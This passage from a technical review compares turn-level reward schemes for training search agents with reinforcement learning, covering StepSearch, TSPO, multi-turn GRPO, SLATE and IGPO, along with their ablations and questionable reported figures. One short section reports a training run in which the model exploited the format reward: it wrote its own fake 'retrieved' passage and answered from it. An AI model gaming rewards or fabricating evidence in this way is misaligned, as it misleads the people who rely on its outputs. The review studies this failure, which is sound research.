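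In Ma and colleagues' data, by contrast, all 10,092 correct answers came with a retrieval hit, and they conclude that an agent must retrieve the answer to succeed. This is hard to believe. Jin and colleagues' untrained seven-billion-parameter model scored 0.181 with no search engine, and such a model should sometimes be right when its searches fail. The test questions also include some whose answer is "yes", which a model could get right without a retrieval hit.

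Wang and colleagues found evidence that some correct answers lack a sound basis. They took test questions that two agents had both answered correctly, one trained with GRPO on the final reward and the other with their own turn reward. They removed the final answers and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, to work out each answer from the reasoning alone. For the GRPO agents, it succeeded on 91 per cent of the questions with the three-billion-parameter model and 89 per cent with the seven-billion one. The lowest rates were on MuSiQue, at 84 and 76 per cent. This test is looser than checking for a retrieval hit, because the reasoning may include a fact that the agent remembered rather than retrieved.

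### Longer episodes

All of these measurements come from short episodes. Liu and colleagues allowed at most five turns, and Wang and colleagues allowed ten. Agents that fix software or operate a computer take far more. Zhang cites one set-up for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming issues, in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If a single final reward gives too little feedback for training over five turns, the problem should be much worse over 64.

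How much the signal weakens is harder to say. Zhang argues that with 100 turns and a 0/1 reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than in a single turn, because the noise in the update grows with the number of actions that share one reward. Later in the same survey, Zhang denies that any universal multiplier exists, since the noise also depends on the baseline, the mix of rollouts, and how the updates for different actions correlate. The later statement is more reliable. Zhang's experimental evidence is more modest. For example, in the RAGEN study, agents trained on one reward per episode settled into repeating the same safe behaviour.

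Length is only part of the difficulty. Zhang argues that a few decisions in a long episode matter enormously while most hardly matter, and that the decisive ones can often be identified only afterwards. Choosing the wrong tool can ruin an attempt that careless formatting would not, yet the final-answer reward gives both the same credit. The most direct way to measure an action's contribution is to rerun the episode with that action changed, but this is often impossible because a web page or database may have changed since.

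Zhang shows that without such reruns, a log of the episode may not reveal even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a hidden condition, such as the state of a server, determines which of two actions an agent picks, and the agent succeeds every time. Perhaps the first action would always have worked and the second would have failed half the time, or the reverse. Both possibilities fit the log, so no calculation on it can tell them apart.

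A final reward cannot identify the turn that mattered, and a turn reward computed from the same log measures only something the designer hopes will correlate with a turn's real contribution, such as whether a passage contained the answer. Of the 42 methods that Zhang's survey analyses in full, 32 address the difficulty of checking intermediate steps in some way.

In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) see the same pattern across 1,547 papers on long tasks. A single reward or pass-fail check becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and researchers respond by building denser signals for individual steps. The corpus shows what researchers are working on but does not measure how quickly the single signal becomes less informative. Chen, Wang and Qu also warn that researchers may train and evaluate long-running agents with step-level signals that share the same assumptions about progress.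 Liu and colleagues, for example, use the hit test both to measure evidence support and, in their proposed remedy, to adjust credit during training.

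## Rewarding each search by what it retrieves

A trainer can learn more about a search by scoring the passages it returned than by checking only the final answer, but this requires a standard for what the search should have found. *StepSearch* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used gold documents, the passages that hold the evidence for each part of a question. In 2026 other groups used only the gold answer. That takes much less labeling, but a search that finds a necessary intermediate fact may earn no reward by itself.

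### StepSearch's training data

StepSearch built its reference search queries from MuSiQue, a dataset of multi-hop questions already divided into sub-questions. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to fill out the sub-questions and their answers, and to write several search queries for each sub-question. It then sent every query to sources such as Google, Bing and a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and kept those that got valid results from at least half of the sources, about 60,000 in all.

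The training set had about 19,000 questions, roughly a ninth of the number used for Search-R1. During training, the agent searched a collection built from MuSiQue that was about 0.35 per cent of the size of the Wikipedia collection used for testing.

### The search-key reward and the turn reward

At the end of a rollout the agent receives

final reward = answer F1 + weight × search-key reward

The answer F1 counts as zero if the format is wrong. For each sub-question, the search-key reward takes the highest word-overlap F1 between any query the agent wrote and any reference query, then averages these scores. If the reference is "singer Curious fragrance" and the agent writes "singer Curious perfume", the score is 0.67, although a search engine might return the same passages for both.

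The agent also receives a turn reward after each search:

turn reward = coverage gain − redundancy penalty

Coverage gain measures how much closer the retrieved passages have come to the gold documents. The program represents each text by TF-IDF, a method that counts words and gives rare ones more weight. It then computes the cosine similarity of two texts, which is 0 if they share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. For gold document i, let cᵢ(t) be the highest similarity reached by any passage from turn t, and let mᵢ(t−1) be the highest reached in earlier turns, starting at 0. With n gold documents,

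coverage gain(t) = (1/n) × Σᵢ max(cᵢ(t) − mᵢ(t−1), 0)

The redundancy penalty is the share of the turn's passages that an earlier turn also returned. The table gives an example with two gold documents, A and B, and three passages per search.

| Turn | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Coverage gain | Redundancy penalty | Turn reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | (0.6 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
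| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | (0 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.35 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 3 | no higher | no higher | 0 | 3/3 = 1 | −1 |

In turn 2 the agent gets no reward for document A, because the similarity of 0.5 is below the 0.6 it already reached. Over a whole rollout, the gains sum to the average of the best similarities, which is 0.7 here and can never exceed 1. The agent therefore earns nothing more by retrieving the same document again.

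The penalties have no such limit, so one wholly redundant search can lower the total reward as much as a wrong answer does. Suppose the agent in the example answers correctly after turn 3. Leaving the search-key reward aside, it earns 1 + 0.35 + 0.02 − 1 = 0.37. It would have earned the same if it had stopped after turn 2 and answered wrongly.

The training program puts each turn reward on the last token of its search round, as Wei and colleagues do, and the final reward on the last token of the rollout.

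The researchers added the penalty because their agents kept repeating searches to confirm what they had already found. In a rollout from early in training, the agent had to name the institution that publishes a journal named after the state where the Eastwood Park Historic District is located. The first search returned a passage on the district, and the agent correctly placed it in Minot, North Dakota. It then searched for the district's location anyway, and two of the three titles it retrieved were repeats. In a rollout from late in training, on a different question, the agent needed two searches and retrieved no repeated titles. Both rollouts are selected examples that illustrate the penalty's purpose.

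### StepSearch against PPO and GRPO

Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared StepSearch with PPO and GRPO trained only on answer F1. The table gives exact-match scores for the base versions of Qwen2.5, which searched the 2018 Wikipedia.

| Model and method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, StepSearch | 0.329 | 0.339 | 0.181 | 0.328 |
| 3B, PPO | 0.223 | 0.225 | 0.090 | 0.176 |
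| 3B, GRPO | 0.256 | 0.256 | 0.114 | 0.224 |
| 7B, StepSearch | 0.380 | 0.385 | 0.216 | 0.467 |
| 7B, PPO | 0.374 | 0.282 | 0.198 | 0.432 |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.351 | 0.266 | 0.202 | 0.400 |

With a three-billion-parameter model, StepSearch doubled PPO's score on MuSiQue and gained at least ten points on each of the other datasets. With a seven-billion-parameter model, it gained less than two points on MuSiQue and made a large gain only on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The 0.467 on Bamboogle doesn't match a whole number of correct answers out of 125, since 58 give 0.464 and 59 give 0.472. It may be an average over several runs or an error.

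The researchers also tested the published Search-R1 models. At seven billion parameters, each method did better on a dataset it had trained on. The Search-R1 base model, trained on HotpotQA, scored 0.432 there against 0.380 for StepSearch. StepSearch, trained on MuSiQue, scored 0.216 there against 0.206 for Search-R1. The researchers nevertheless concluded that StepSearch consistently did better. They acknowledge that they do not know how StepSearch would perform with as much training data as Search-R1 had.

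### Which of the rewards did the work

StepSearch adds three things to the answer reward. The researchers also trained versions with some of them left out, testing different combinations at the two model sizes. The table gives the plain average of exact match over the same four test sets.

| Added to the answer reward | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (PPO) | 0.179 | 0.322 |
| Search-key reward | 0.199 | 0.324 |
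| Redundancy penalty | 0.190 | not tested |
| Coverage gain | 0.298 | not tested |
| Coverage gain and penalty | 0.300 | 0.357 |
| Search-key reward and penalty | not tested | 0.340 |
| Search-key reward and coverage gain | not tested | 0.315 |
| All three | 0.294 | 0.362 |

For the small model, coverage gain accounts for nearly all of the improvement. For the larger model, the penalty seems to matter just as much, because training with coverage gain and the search-key reward but no penalty did slightly worse than plain PPO. Some of this may be noise, since each setting has only one score. Adding the search-key reward to the turn rewards made almost no difference to final accuracy at either size.

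The reward sped up early learning. But when it was the only added reward, some training runs collapsed and the model produced incoherent text. In one published rollout, the model had to give the birth date of the leader who wanted to unify Germany. Its first search worked, but it closed its second query with a malformed marker, so no search took place, and it wrote its own "retrieved" passage about Otto von Bismarck. It repeated the malformed query several times and answered "1 April 1815". That is Bismarck's birthday, but the dataset's listed answer is 1862.

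The researchers attribute the collapse to the model finding a way to exploit the format reward. The search-key formula may have contributed, because it counts only the best match for each sub-question, so further queries can never lower the score. The collapse cannot have happened in every case, because the small model with only this addition still scored a little above PPO.

In another variant, the small model had to answer each sub-question along the way and received credit for those answers at the end. Without comparing documents, this variant averaged 0.280, not far below the versions with coverage gain.

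### TSPO

Ma and colleagues, whose counts of near misses came up earlier, wanted a turn reward that requires no annotation. In their method, TSPO, the program looks for the first turn whose search results contain the gold answer. It then gives each turn a reward as follows:

- 1 for every turn, if the final answer is correct;
- α for every turn up to and including the first hit, if the final answer is wrong;
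- 0 otherwise.

The trainer then normalises rewards within the group, as GRPO does, but separately for each turn. It compares a rollout's first turn with the other rollouts' first turns, its second with their second turns, and so on. If a rollout ends early, the trainer fills its missing turns with its last reward for this comparison.

Suppose that three rollouts for a question all end in wrong answers. Rollout A finds the gold answer in turn 1, rollout B finds it in turn 3, and rollout C never does. Ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from this group. With α = 1, TSPO gives these advantages:

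| Rollout | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (hit in turn 1) | 0.71 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| B (hit in turn 3) | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| C (no hit) | −1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

Unlike a rule that rewards only the turn that found the answer, TSPO can also credit earlier searches that helped. On the fragrance question, the search that identified Britney Spears returned nothing about McComb, but TSPO would still credit it if a later search did. However, it would credit a useless search in the same way. Rollout B gets a higher reward than rollout A, and would do so even if its first two searches had been useless.

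The value of α hardly matters, because in a group of wrong answers every reward is either 0 or α, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels α out. Ma and colleagues got similar results with α = 0.5 and α = 1.

They also found that TSPO worked best when they used it only for groups in which every answer was wrong. With the three-billion-parameter model, exact match averaged 0.254 over the four multi-hop sets without turn rewards, 0.295 with turn rewards in all groups, and 0.300 with turn rewards only in the all-wrong groups. About two-thirds of the gain from 0.254 to 0.300 comes from Bamboogle, where the score rose from 0.208 to 0.328, or 15 more questions answered correctly. The other three sets gained between one and three points each.

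The method adds little training time. Each training step took 269 seconds with the small model, compared with 244 for Search-R1, while steps with the larger model were slightly faster than Search-R1's.

Ma and colleagues claim that TSPO consistently outperforms methods with more elaborate turn rewards, including StepSearch. In their table, however, StepSearch scores higher on MuSiQue, by 0.226 to 0.151 at seven billion parameters and by 0.174 to 0.126 at three billion. TSPO scores higher on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and, narrowly, Bamboogle. As with Search-R1, the training data differ, since TSPO trained on NQ and HotpotQA, so we can't tell from this comparison whether gold documents are worth having.

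### Answer coverage in conversational search

In a conversation, a user's question often depends on what came before, so an agent has to rewrite "and where was she born?" before it can search. Mo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for this with GRPO and the reward

total = answer score + 0.5 × (answer coverage + action reward)

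When the gold answer is short, answer coverage is 1 if the answer appears in the top three passages for any of the agent's queries, and 0 if not. When the gold answer is long, coverage is the F1 between the passages and the answer for the query that scores highest. The action reward is 1 for correctly choosing to ask for clarification or decline to answer, and −0.5 for a wrong choice. This reward applied to only one of the two training datasets.

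The paper calls its coverage term "information gain", but the formula does not subtract what earlier queries had found. It is also not a turn reward, since it goes into one total for the whole rollout. It resembles the retrieval reward that did not help Jin and colleagues, except that Mo and colleagues give it whether or not the answer is right, while Jin and colleagues gave theirs only when the answer was wrong. For a short question, a right answer earns 1.5 with evidence and 1 from memory, so the agent has a reason to look things up.

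The table shows the effect of removing the coverage reward from Mo and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter model. NDCG@3 measures whether the relevant passages are near the top of the first three results. A small language model gave the judge scores. The first two datasets were used in training.

| Dataset | NDCG@3, without → with | Answer F1, without → with | Judge score, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
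| TopiOCQA | 26.7 → 29.4 | 37.8 → 40.3 | not reported |
| INSCIT | 23.5 → 30.8 | 17.6 → 30.1 | 54.8 → 58.5 |
| QReCC | 37.0 → 39.3 | 11.2 → 27.4 | 60.7 → 63.6 |
| CORAL | 32.6 → 34.9 | 14.8 → 28.9 | 44.7 → 46.8 |

Retrieval improved on every dataset, most of all on INSCIT. Answer F1 rose far more than the judge scores on the last three datasets, which suggests that the answers shared more words with the gold answers without becoming much more correct. It is unclear why a reward computed only from passages would change the wording of answers so much. The three-billion-parameter version of the full system scored slightly below Search-R1 on TopiOCQA, with an F1 of 25.2 against 26.1.

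The F1 rule for long answers is crude. If a 50-word answer appeared in full within 300 words of retrieved text, the F1 would be only 0.29, because most of the retrieved words are not in the answer. Short or repetitive passages could score higher without containing more of the evidence.

Other researchers have kept the condition that retrieval earns a reward only when the final answer is wrong. In *SIGHT* (2026), the agent extracts evidence from its search results and receives a reward of 0.2 if this evidence contains the gold answer but its final answer earns nothing.

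### Whether gold documents are worth the cost

StepSearch needed reference queries, which GPT-4o wrote and search engines checked, and gold documents, which MuSiQue already supplied. The ablations suggest that the reference queries barely justified the work of producing them. Gold documents helped much more, but most questions people ask don't come with them.

Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, tested their value more fairly. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 14,000 generated questions, each with annotated sub-questions and supporting passages. One version rewarded the share of sub-questions whose passages the agent had found. Another, otherwise identical, rewarded only a match between the retrieved text and the gold answer. They applied each reward in two ways, as a bonus on the rollout's total or as extra credit on the query that earned it. The table shows F1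 scores averaged over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, with 512 questions from each.

| Reward | Bonus on the rollout's total | Credit on the query |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated passages | 47.5 | 50.2 |
| Match with the gold answer | 47.4 | 48.5 |

The average was 45.3 with only the outcome reward, so the gold answer alone gave about two-thirds of the best improvement. Annotation added 1.7 points when the credit went to the query, but nothing when the reward was added to the total. On HotpotQA, the answer match did slightly better than annotation even with credit on the query.

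Huang and colleagues also tried withholding credit for a fact until the agent had found the facts it depends on. When credit went to the query, this lowered average F1 over all seven test sets from 54.3 to 53.0. StepSearch's coverage gain ignores the order in which the agent finds documents, which probably does little harm.

Their program checks whether the agent retrieved the annotated passages themselves, which is stricter than StepSearch's TF-IDF similarity, a measure of shared vocabulary. In one StepSearch rollout, the agent asked where the radio station KBQI is and got passages about KBQI, KBIK and KBIF. The KBIK passage, which describes an FM radio station licensed in Kansas, shares several words with the gold document but doesn't help answer the question. A newspaper article that placed KBQI in Albuquerque in very different words would answer the sub-question, but it might score lower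 than the KBIK passage.

This probably did limited harm in StepSearch's training, where the library came from MuSiQue and a good search could return the gold document itself. On the open web, the same fact appears on many pages in different wordings, so similarity to one chosen page would be a less reliable measure of a good search.

Researchers can also base the reward on annotations where they exist and on the gold answer elsewhere. *SEEDS* (2026) trains an agent that reads previews of documents and chooses which to open. For HotpotQA, it rewards opening a document whose title is on the annotated list, so a document that supplies only an intermediate fact still counts. Opening an unlisted document that contains the answer is neither rewarded nor penalized. For NQ, it rewards opening any document that contains the gold answer.

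## Placing the reward at the end or after every turn

Whatever a trainer rewards in a search, the training program can give the reward right after that search or add it to the final score. Wei and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the two. In the first version of their paper, *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, May 2025), the agents could search only once. The revised paper adds PPO, longer rollouts and a puzzle game.

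### Three reward structures

Wei and colleagues compare using the outcome reward alone (the terminal structure) with two ways of also using turn rewards. In the merged structure, the agent gets the sum of the turn rewards at the end, along with the outcome reward. In the per-turn structure, the agent gets each turn reward as soon as that turn ends.

The table shows all three for the rollout that answered the fragrance question correctly. The turn rewards follow the scoring rules that Wei and colleagues use for PPO, described below, on the assumption that the scorer rates the third search as useless.

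| Step | Terminal | Merged | Per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for Curious | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Search for Spears's birthplace | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Search for McComb | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Final answer | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The merged and per-turn structures always give the same total reward, called the return, so any two agents rank the same under both. If one structure trains a better agent from the same turn rewards, the improvement must come from where the reward is placed.

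Wei and colleagues use PPO with γ and λ both 1, so a step's advantage is the reward still to come minus the critic's forecast of it. The reward still to come is 1.3 at every step in the merged column, and 1.3, 1.0, 0.8 and 1.0 in the per-turn column. The gap at each step is the reward earned in earlier turns. A perfect critic would include that amount in its forecast for the merged structure, so the advantages would be identical. A real critic has to estimate from the text how well each earlier turn scored, and its errors add noise to the update.

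GRPO has no critic to tell the turns apart, so the merged structure loses more.

### Multi-turn GRPO

The remedy that Wei and colleagues propose for GRPO is to normalise the two kinds of reward separately. For an agent that searches once and then answers,

search-turn advantage = normalised turn reward + w × normalised outcome reward

answer-turn advantage = normalised outcome reward

where w is a weight and the trainer normalises each reward within the group, as in ordinary GRPO. The search gets credit for its own result and for the answer that followed, while the answer gets credit only for itself.

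Take four rollouts. A search earns 0.7 if its results contain the gold answer and 0.2 if it merely runs without an error, and a right answer earns 1. (The real outcome reward has further parts.) With w = 1, the advantages are:

| Rollout | Terminal, all turns | Merged, all turns | Multi-turn, search | Multi-turn, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit, right answer | 1 | 1.34 | 2 | 1 |
| Hit, wrong answer | −1 | −0.45 | 0 | −1 |
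| No hit, right answer | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 1 |
| No hit, wrong answer | −1 | −1.34 | −2 | −1 |

In the second row, the terminal reward penalizes a good search. The merged reward reduces that penalty, but it also reduces the penalty for the misreading that followed. Multi-turn GRPO gives the search neither credit nor penalty and penalizes the wrong answer in full. With w below 1, the search would receive positive credit.

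The method needs many more rollouts when the agent can search more than once. Attempts in a group can be compared fairly only if they start from the same text, but after the first search each rollout has different passages in its context. To compare second turns fairly, the trainer has to sample a group of them after each first turn, and do the same for every later turn. For groups of G and rollouts of K turns, Wei and colleagues put the total at G^(K−1) rollouts per question. With G = 8 and K = 4 that is 8³ = 512, while the systems described so far use between 5 and 16.

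### The two-turn test

Wei and colleagues tested multi-turn GRPO on TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-7B as the base model. The agent could search Wikipedia once before answering, and training ran for 300 steps with 21 rollouts per question. The table gives their validation scores for tool calls, hits and format as percentages of the maximum.

| Model | Successful tool calls | Retrieval hits | Format score | Exact match |
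|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28 | 19 | 78 | 0.047 |
| GRPO, terminal reward | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| GRPO, merged reward | 100 | 74 | 100 | 0.335 |
| Multi-turn GRPO | 100 | 79 | 100 | 0.501 |

The merged and multi-turn agents searched almost equally well, but the multi-turn agent answered better. Dividing exact match by the hit rate gives a rough estimate of how often each agent used a good passage correctly, which is 45 per cent for the merged agent and 64 per cent for the multi-turn one. This fits the four-rollout example, where a good search partly made up for a bad answer under the merged reward. On this evidence, separating the rewards improved the model's reading more than its searching.

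The terminal-reward agent ended up worse than the untrained model. It stopped calling the tool and no longer kept to the required format, although its reward included partial credit for format. Training appears to have broken down, so the result is weak evidence of what a terminal reward can do. Jin and colleagues trained the same base model with GRPO on exact match alone, and it scored 0.560 on TriviaQA, a dataset it hadn't trained on. Their agent could search several times and saw three passages per search, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a score of zero is clearly not the normal result.

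According to the 2025 abstract, the baselines fail to call tools and reach 20 to 30 per cent exact match. Neither baseline in the table fits that description, since one never called the tool and got nothing right, and the other called it every time and got a third right. Wei and colleagues repeated the training ten times. The multi-turn runs varied less than the others, but their tool use dropped sharply around steps 230 to 250 before recovering.

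Another group, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), retrained the method in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, using the same multi-hop training questions and retriever as for a Search-R1 agent trained with GRPO. Its average F1 over the seven test sets was 50.6, against 49.2 for Search-R1. It led by 6.3 points on NQ and 4.8 on TriviaQA, where one search is usually enough, but trailed by 1.9 on MuSiQue and 6.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Wu and colleagues note that the agent retrieved only once per question. This avoided the collapse that Search-R1 suffered just over a quarter of the way through training, but it is a poor strategy for questions that need several searches in sequence.

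### The PPO version and its judge

For longer rollouts Wei and colleagues turned to PPO, which needs no branching because the critic supplies a separate baseline at every token. The turn rewards come from a judge model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. It reads the question, the gold answer and the whole rollout, and scores each search turn by adding up three items:

- 0.1 if the turn follows the format, −0.2 if it doesn't;
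- 0.3 if the retrieved text helps towards the gold answer, 0 if it doesn't;
- −0.1 times the number of searches so far.

A well-formatted, useful search earns 0.3 if it is the agent's first, 0.2 if second, 0.1 if third and nothing if fourth. A well-formatted but useless search earns 0, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3 for the same positions. Useful searches can add up to at most 0.6 in one rollout, so an agent that searches well but answers wrongly still earns less than the reward of 1 for a correct answer.

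A program could check the format and count the searches, but the judge is needed to decide whether a passage helps. Unlike a check for the gold answer, the judge can credit a necessary early step, such as the search that found Britney Spears.

In Wei and colleagues' experiments on NQ, a penalty of 0.1 per search gave the highest accuracy and the most stable training. Without a penalty, the number of turns became erratic, and with a penalty of 0.3, accuracy fell. Changing the limit on turns from four to six made almost no difference.

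The table gives average exact match over the seven test sets for agents trained with PPO.

| Reward structure | Average exact match | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 0.432 | Wei and colleagues' test of the published Search-R1 model |
| Merged | 0.429 | Copied from Jin and colleagues |
| Per turn | 0.447 | Wei and colleagues' own training |

Wei and colleagues report a relative gain of 3.5 per cent over the terminal reward, or 1.5 percentage points in absolute terms.

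The merged agent's average should be 0.419, as Jin and colleagues report, not 0.429. The copied figure probably leaves out Bamboogle, since averaging their other scores gives 0.429. With the correction, the per-turn agent leads the merged one by 2.8 points instead of 1.8.

But the lead can't be attributed to placement, because the two agents were trained with different rewards. Jin and colleagues' retrieval bonus went only to rollouts with a wrong answer, whereas Wei and colleagues' judge scored every search in every rollout and subtracted a penalty for each one. The per-turn agent leads Jin and colleagues' agent without the bonus, which scored 0.434, by 1.3 points. Wei and colleagues plotted training curves for all three structures, with the spread over five runs, but the merged number in their final comparison is the copied one.

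The per-turn agent may also have beaten the terminal-reward agent partly because it kept to the format more reliably. The terminal-reward agent had no format term in its reward, and a broken format can make an agent lose a search or its answer. This probably explains only a small part of the gain, because the format reward that Jin and colleagues added to the final score raised the average by just 0.3 points for this model and algorithm.

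### Sokoban and a multi-agent test

Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, gives a better test of placement, since all the results come from one set of experiments. Wei and colleagues report these percentages after 300 training steps:

| Method | Puzzles solved | Effective actions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, terminal | 7.8 | 26.0 |
| GRPO, merged | 25.8 | 67.7 |
| PPO, terminal | 38.3 | 69.5 |
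| PPO, merged | 50.8 | 84.5 |
| PPO, per turn | 65.6 | 98.7 |

With PPO, adding the turn rewards to the final score raised the success rate by 12.5 percentage points, and giving each reward at the turn that earned it raised the rate by another 14.8. The success rates are all multiples of 1/128, so the test probably used 128 puzzles. The agent trained with turn rewards added to the final score would then have solved 65 of them, and the agent rewarded turn by turn 84. Sampling error alone would seldom produce a gap that large, but variation between training runs might.

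The choice of algorithm mattered even more. PPO with only the terminal reward solved more puzzles than GRPO with the merged reward.

Turn rewards also suit Sokoban better than search because a program can check exactly how each move changed the board, whereas the value of a search is a matter of judgement until the agent has answered.

*Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026), which divides the work of searching among several cooperating agents, includes an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of reward placement in search. Each turn earns the amount by which it raised the answer's F1 score. These amounts add up to roughly the final F1, so rewarding only the final F1 changes the timing of the reward much more than its size. That change lowered performance by an average of 3.9 per cent on single-hop sets and 15.2 per cent on multi-hop sets. The paper attributes the smaller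 single-hop drop to short rollouts, which leave little doubt about which action deserves the credit. The multi-hop drop is probably larger than it would be for a single agent, because the final score also had to be shared among several agents.

### Training on each turn separately

A trainer can also split one long rollout into separate examples, one per turn, instead of placing rewards within it. In this turn-decomposed training, the prompt is the conversation so far and the response is that turn's text. Wei and colleagues trained a search agent this way with PPO for comparison, and the agent earned high turn rewards but answered few questions correctly.

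The likely reason is that cutting the rollout stops later rewards from reaching earlier turns. In an uncut rollout, PPO carries the reward for the final answer back to the first search, so a query that earns 0.3 and leads to the right answer gets more credit than one that earns 0.3 and doesn't. If each turn is a separate episode, both queries get the same credit.

A rollout can be split into turns without losing that link. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assigns every turn the advantage of the whole rollout, calculated from the final reward. The training objective averages over the tokens within each turn and then over the turns, so a short query counts for as much as a long passage of reasoning. As with GRPO, the drawback is that good and bad turns in the same rollout get equal credit.

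### SLATE

Samarinas, Chang and Zamani (2026), in *Truncated Step-Level Sampling with Process Rewards for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, found a cheaper way than G^(K−1) rollouts to compare turns that start from the same text. Their method, SLATE, works through a question one step at a time:

1. From the text so far, the model writes five alternative next steps. Each contains some reasoning and then either a query or a final answer.
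2. A judge model, Google's Gemma3-27B, scores all five.
3. The trainer normalises the scores within the five, as GRPO does, to get an advantage for each.
4. The program picks one of the five at random, favouring the high scorers, runs its search if it has one, and adds the step to the text.
5. The process repeats until the program picks a final answer or the agent has taken four steps.

Only one alternative continues at each step, so four steps require 20 short samples. Their total length is about that of five complete rollouts.

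The judge gives one score of −1, 0 or 1 to the reasoning and another to the query or answer. It sees the gold answer only when scoring a final answer. It scores each query before the search engine runs it, so the reward depends on how promising the query looks, whereas StepSearch and Wei and colleagues reward a search for what it found.

An agent that answers also gets a bonus of 0.1 × (4 − t) / 4 at step t, so an answer at the first step earns an extra 0.075 and one at the fourth earns nothing extra. Normalisation can magnify this small bonus. Suppose four alternatives are excellent queries scoring 2 each and the fifth is a correct answer at the first step, scoring 2.075. The standard deviation of the five scores is 0.03, so the answer gets an advantage of 2 and each query gets −0.5. The model learns to stop searching once it can answer, but also not to check an answer it already has.

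#### The variance theorem

Samarinas and colleagues prove that SLATE's sampling makes advantages less noisy. Suppose a rollout has T steps and its total reward is the sum of the step rewards r₁ to r_T. Ordinary GRPO with a merged reward compares rollouts by their totals, so the advantage of each step varies with the rewards of all T steps. SLATE holds the earlier steps fixed and ignores the later ones, so the advantage of step t varies only with r_t. If the step rewards are independent, given the text before them, and about equally variable, the variance of the total is at least T times the variance of one step. With four steps, SLATE's advantages would have at most a quarter of the variance.

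A weaker result, that SLATE's variance is never higher, assumes only that a good step does not tend to lower the rewards of later steps. Search can violate this assumption because a first query that finds everything leaves the agent with nothing useful to look for, and the judge gives −1 to redundant queries.

The proof also omits the last operation in both methods, dividing by the group's standard deviation. After that division, the advantages in any group have a variance of 1, however the trainer sampled them. SLATE's remaining benefit is that differences between its advantages reflect only one step.

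Ignoring the later steps also has the drawback that SLATE's reward for a query doesn't depend on whether the query led to a right answer. The method relies on the judge to predict this. Samarinas and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may introduce bias, but argue that the bias is typically small if the judge is well calibrated.

#### What SLATE gained

Samarinas and colleagues trained SLATE on the same questions as Search-R1. With seven billion parameters, SLATE's average exact match over the seven test sets was 0.461, against 0.431 for Search-R1. The largest gains at that size were on Bamboogle (6.2 points) and MuSiQue (5.1 points). With three billion parameters, SLATE averaged 0.396 and Search-R1 averaged 0.303.

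SLATE's gain for the smaller model is less impressive than it looks, because Jin and colleagues reached an average of 0.389 with the same model by adding a format reward to the final score. SLATE did better than that agent on MuSiQue (0.216 against 0.150) and Bamboogle (0.361 against 0.323), but slightly worse on the other five datasets. For the larger model, the format reward brought the average only to 0.434, nearly three points below SLATE's.

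Samarinas and colleagues also removed parts of the method from the larger model. These are averages over the four multi-hop sets.

| Version | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.361 |
| SLATE's sampling, exact match at the final step only | 0.368 |
| SLATE's sampling, exact match in place of the judge | 0.377 |
| Judge rewards, complete rollouts | 0.390 |
| Full SLATE | 0.401 |

The judge improved results more than the sampling did. Judge rewards on ordinary rollouts gained 2.9 points over Search-R1, and sampling from a shared prefix added 1.1. The two versions without the judge were bound to do poorly because they rewarded only final answers, so five alternative queries would all score zero and training couldn't favor any of them. Samarinas and colleagues describe those two versions in almost the same terms, so the reason for the 0.9-point difference between them is unclear.

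With judge rewards but only one sample per step, which leaves no group to compare it with, the model still averaged 0.373. The average was 0.393 with three samples, 0.401 with five and 0.399 with seven.

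## Rewarding a rise in the probability of the correct answer

SLATE needs a separate judge model to score each step, and a program that searches the retrieved text for the gold answer gives no credit for a passage that supplies only an intermediate fact. Wang and colleagues tried to avoid both problems with IGPO (Information Gain-based Policy Optimization), introduced in October 2025. After each turn, IGPO measures the probability that the model being trained assigns to the gold answer. The turn's reward is the change in that probability since the previous turn.

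### How IGPO computes the reward

After each turn, the training program adds a stock sentence ("Now there's enough information to answer") and the gold answer to the rollout so far. The model writes nothing at this point. The program only reads the probability that the model assigns to each token of the gold answer, given everything before that token, and averages the logarithms:

score(t) = average log-probability of the gold answer's tokens, given the question and turns 1 to t

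gain(t) = score(t) − score(t−1)

The first score, score(0), comes from the question alone. The last turn, when the agent answers, instead earns the outcome reward, which is the answer's F1 or a penalty for broken format.

The table gives an invented example with three searches.

| Text so far | Score | Typical probability per answer token | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | −3.0 | 0.05 | |
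| After search 1 | −2.2 | 0.11 | 0.8 |
| After search 2 | −2.4 | 0.09 | −0.2 |
| After search 3 | −0.6 | 0.55 | 1.8 |

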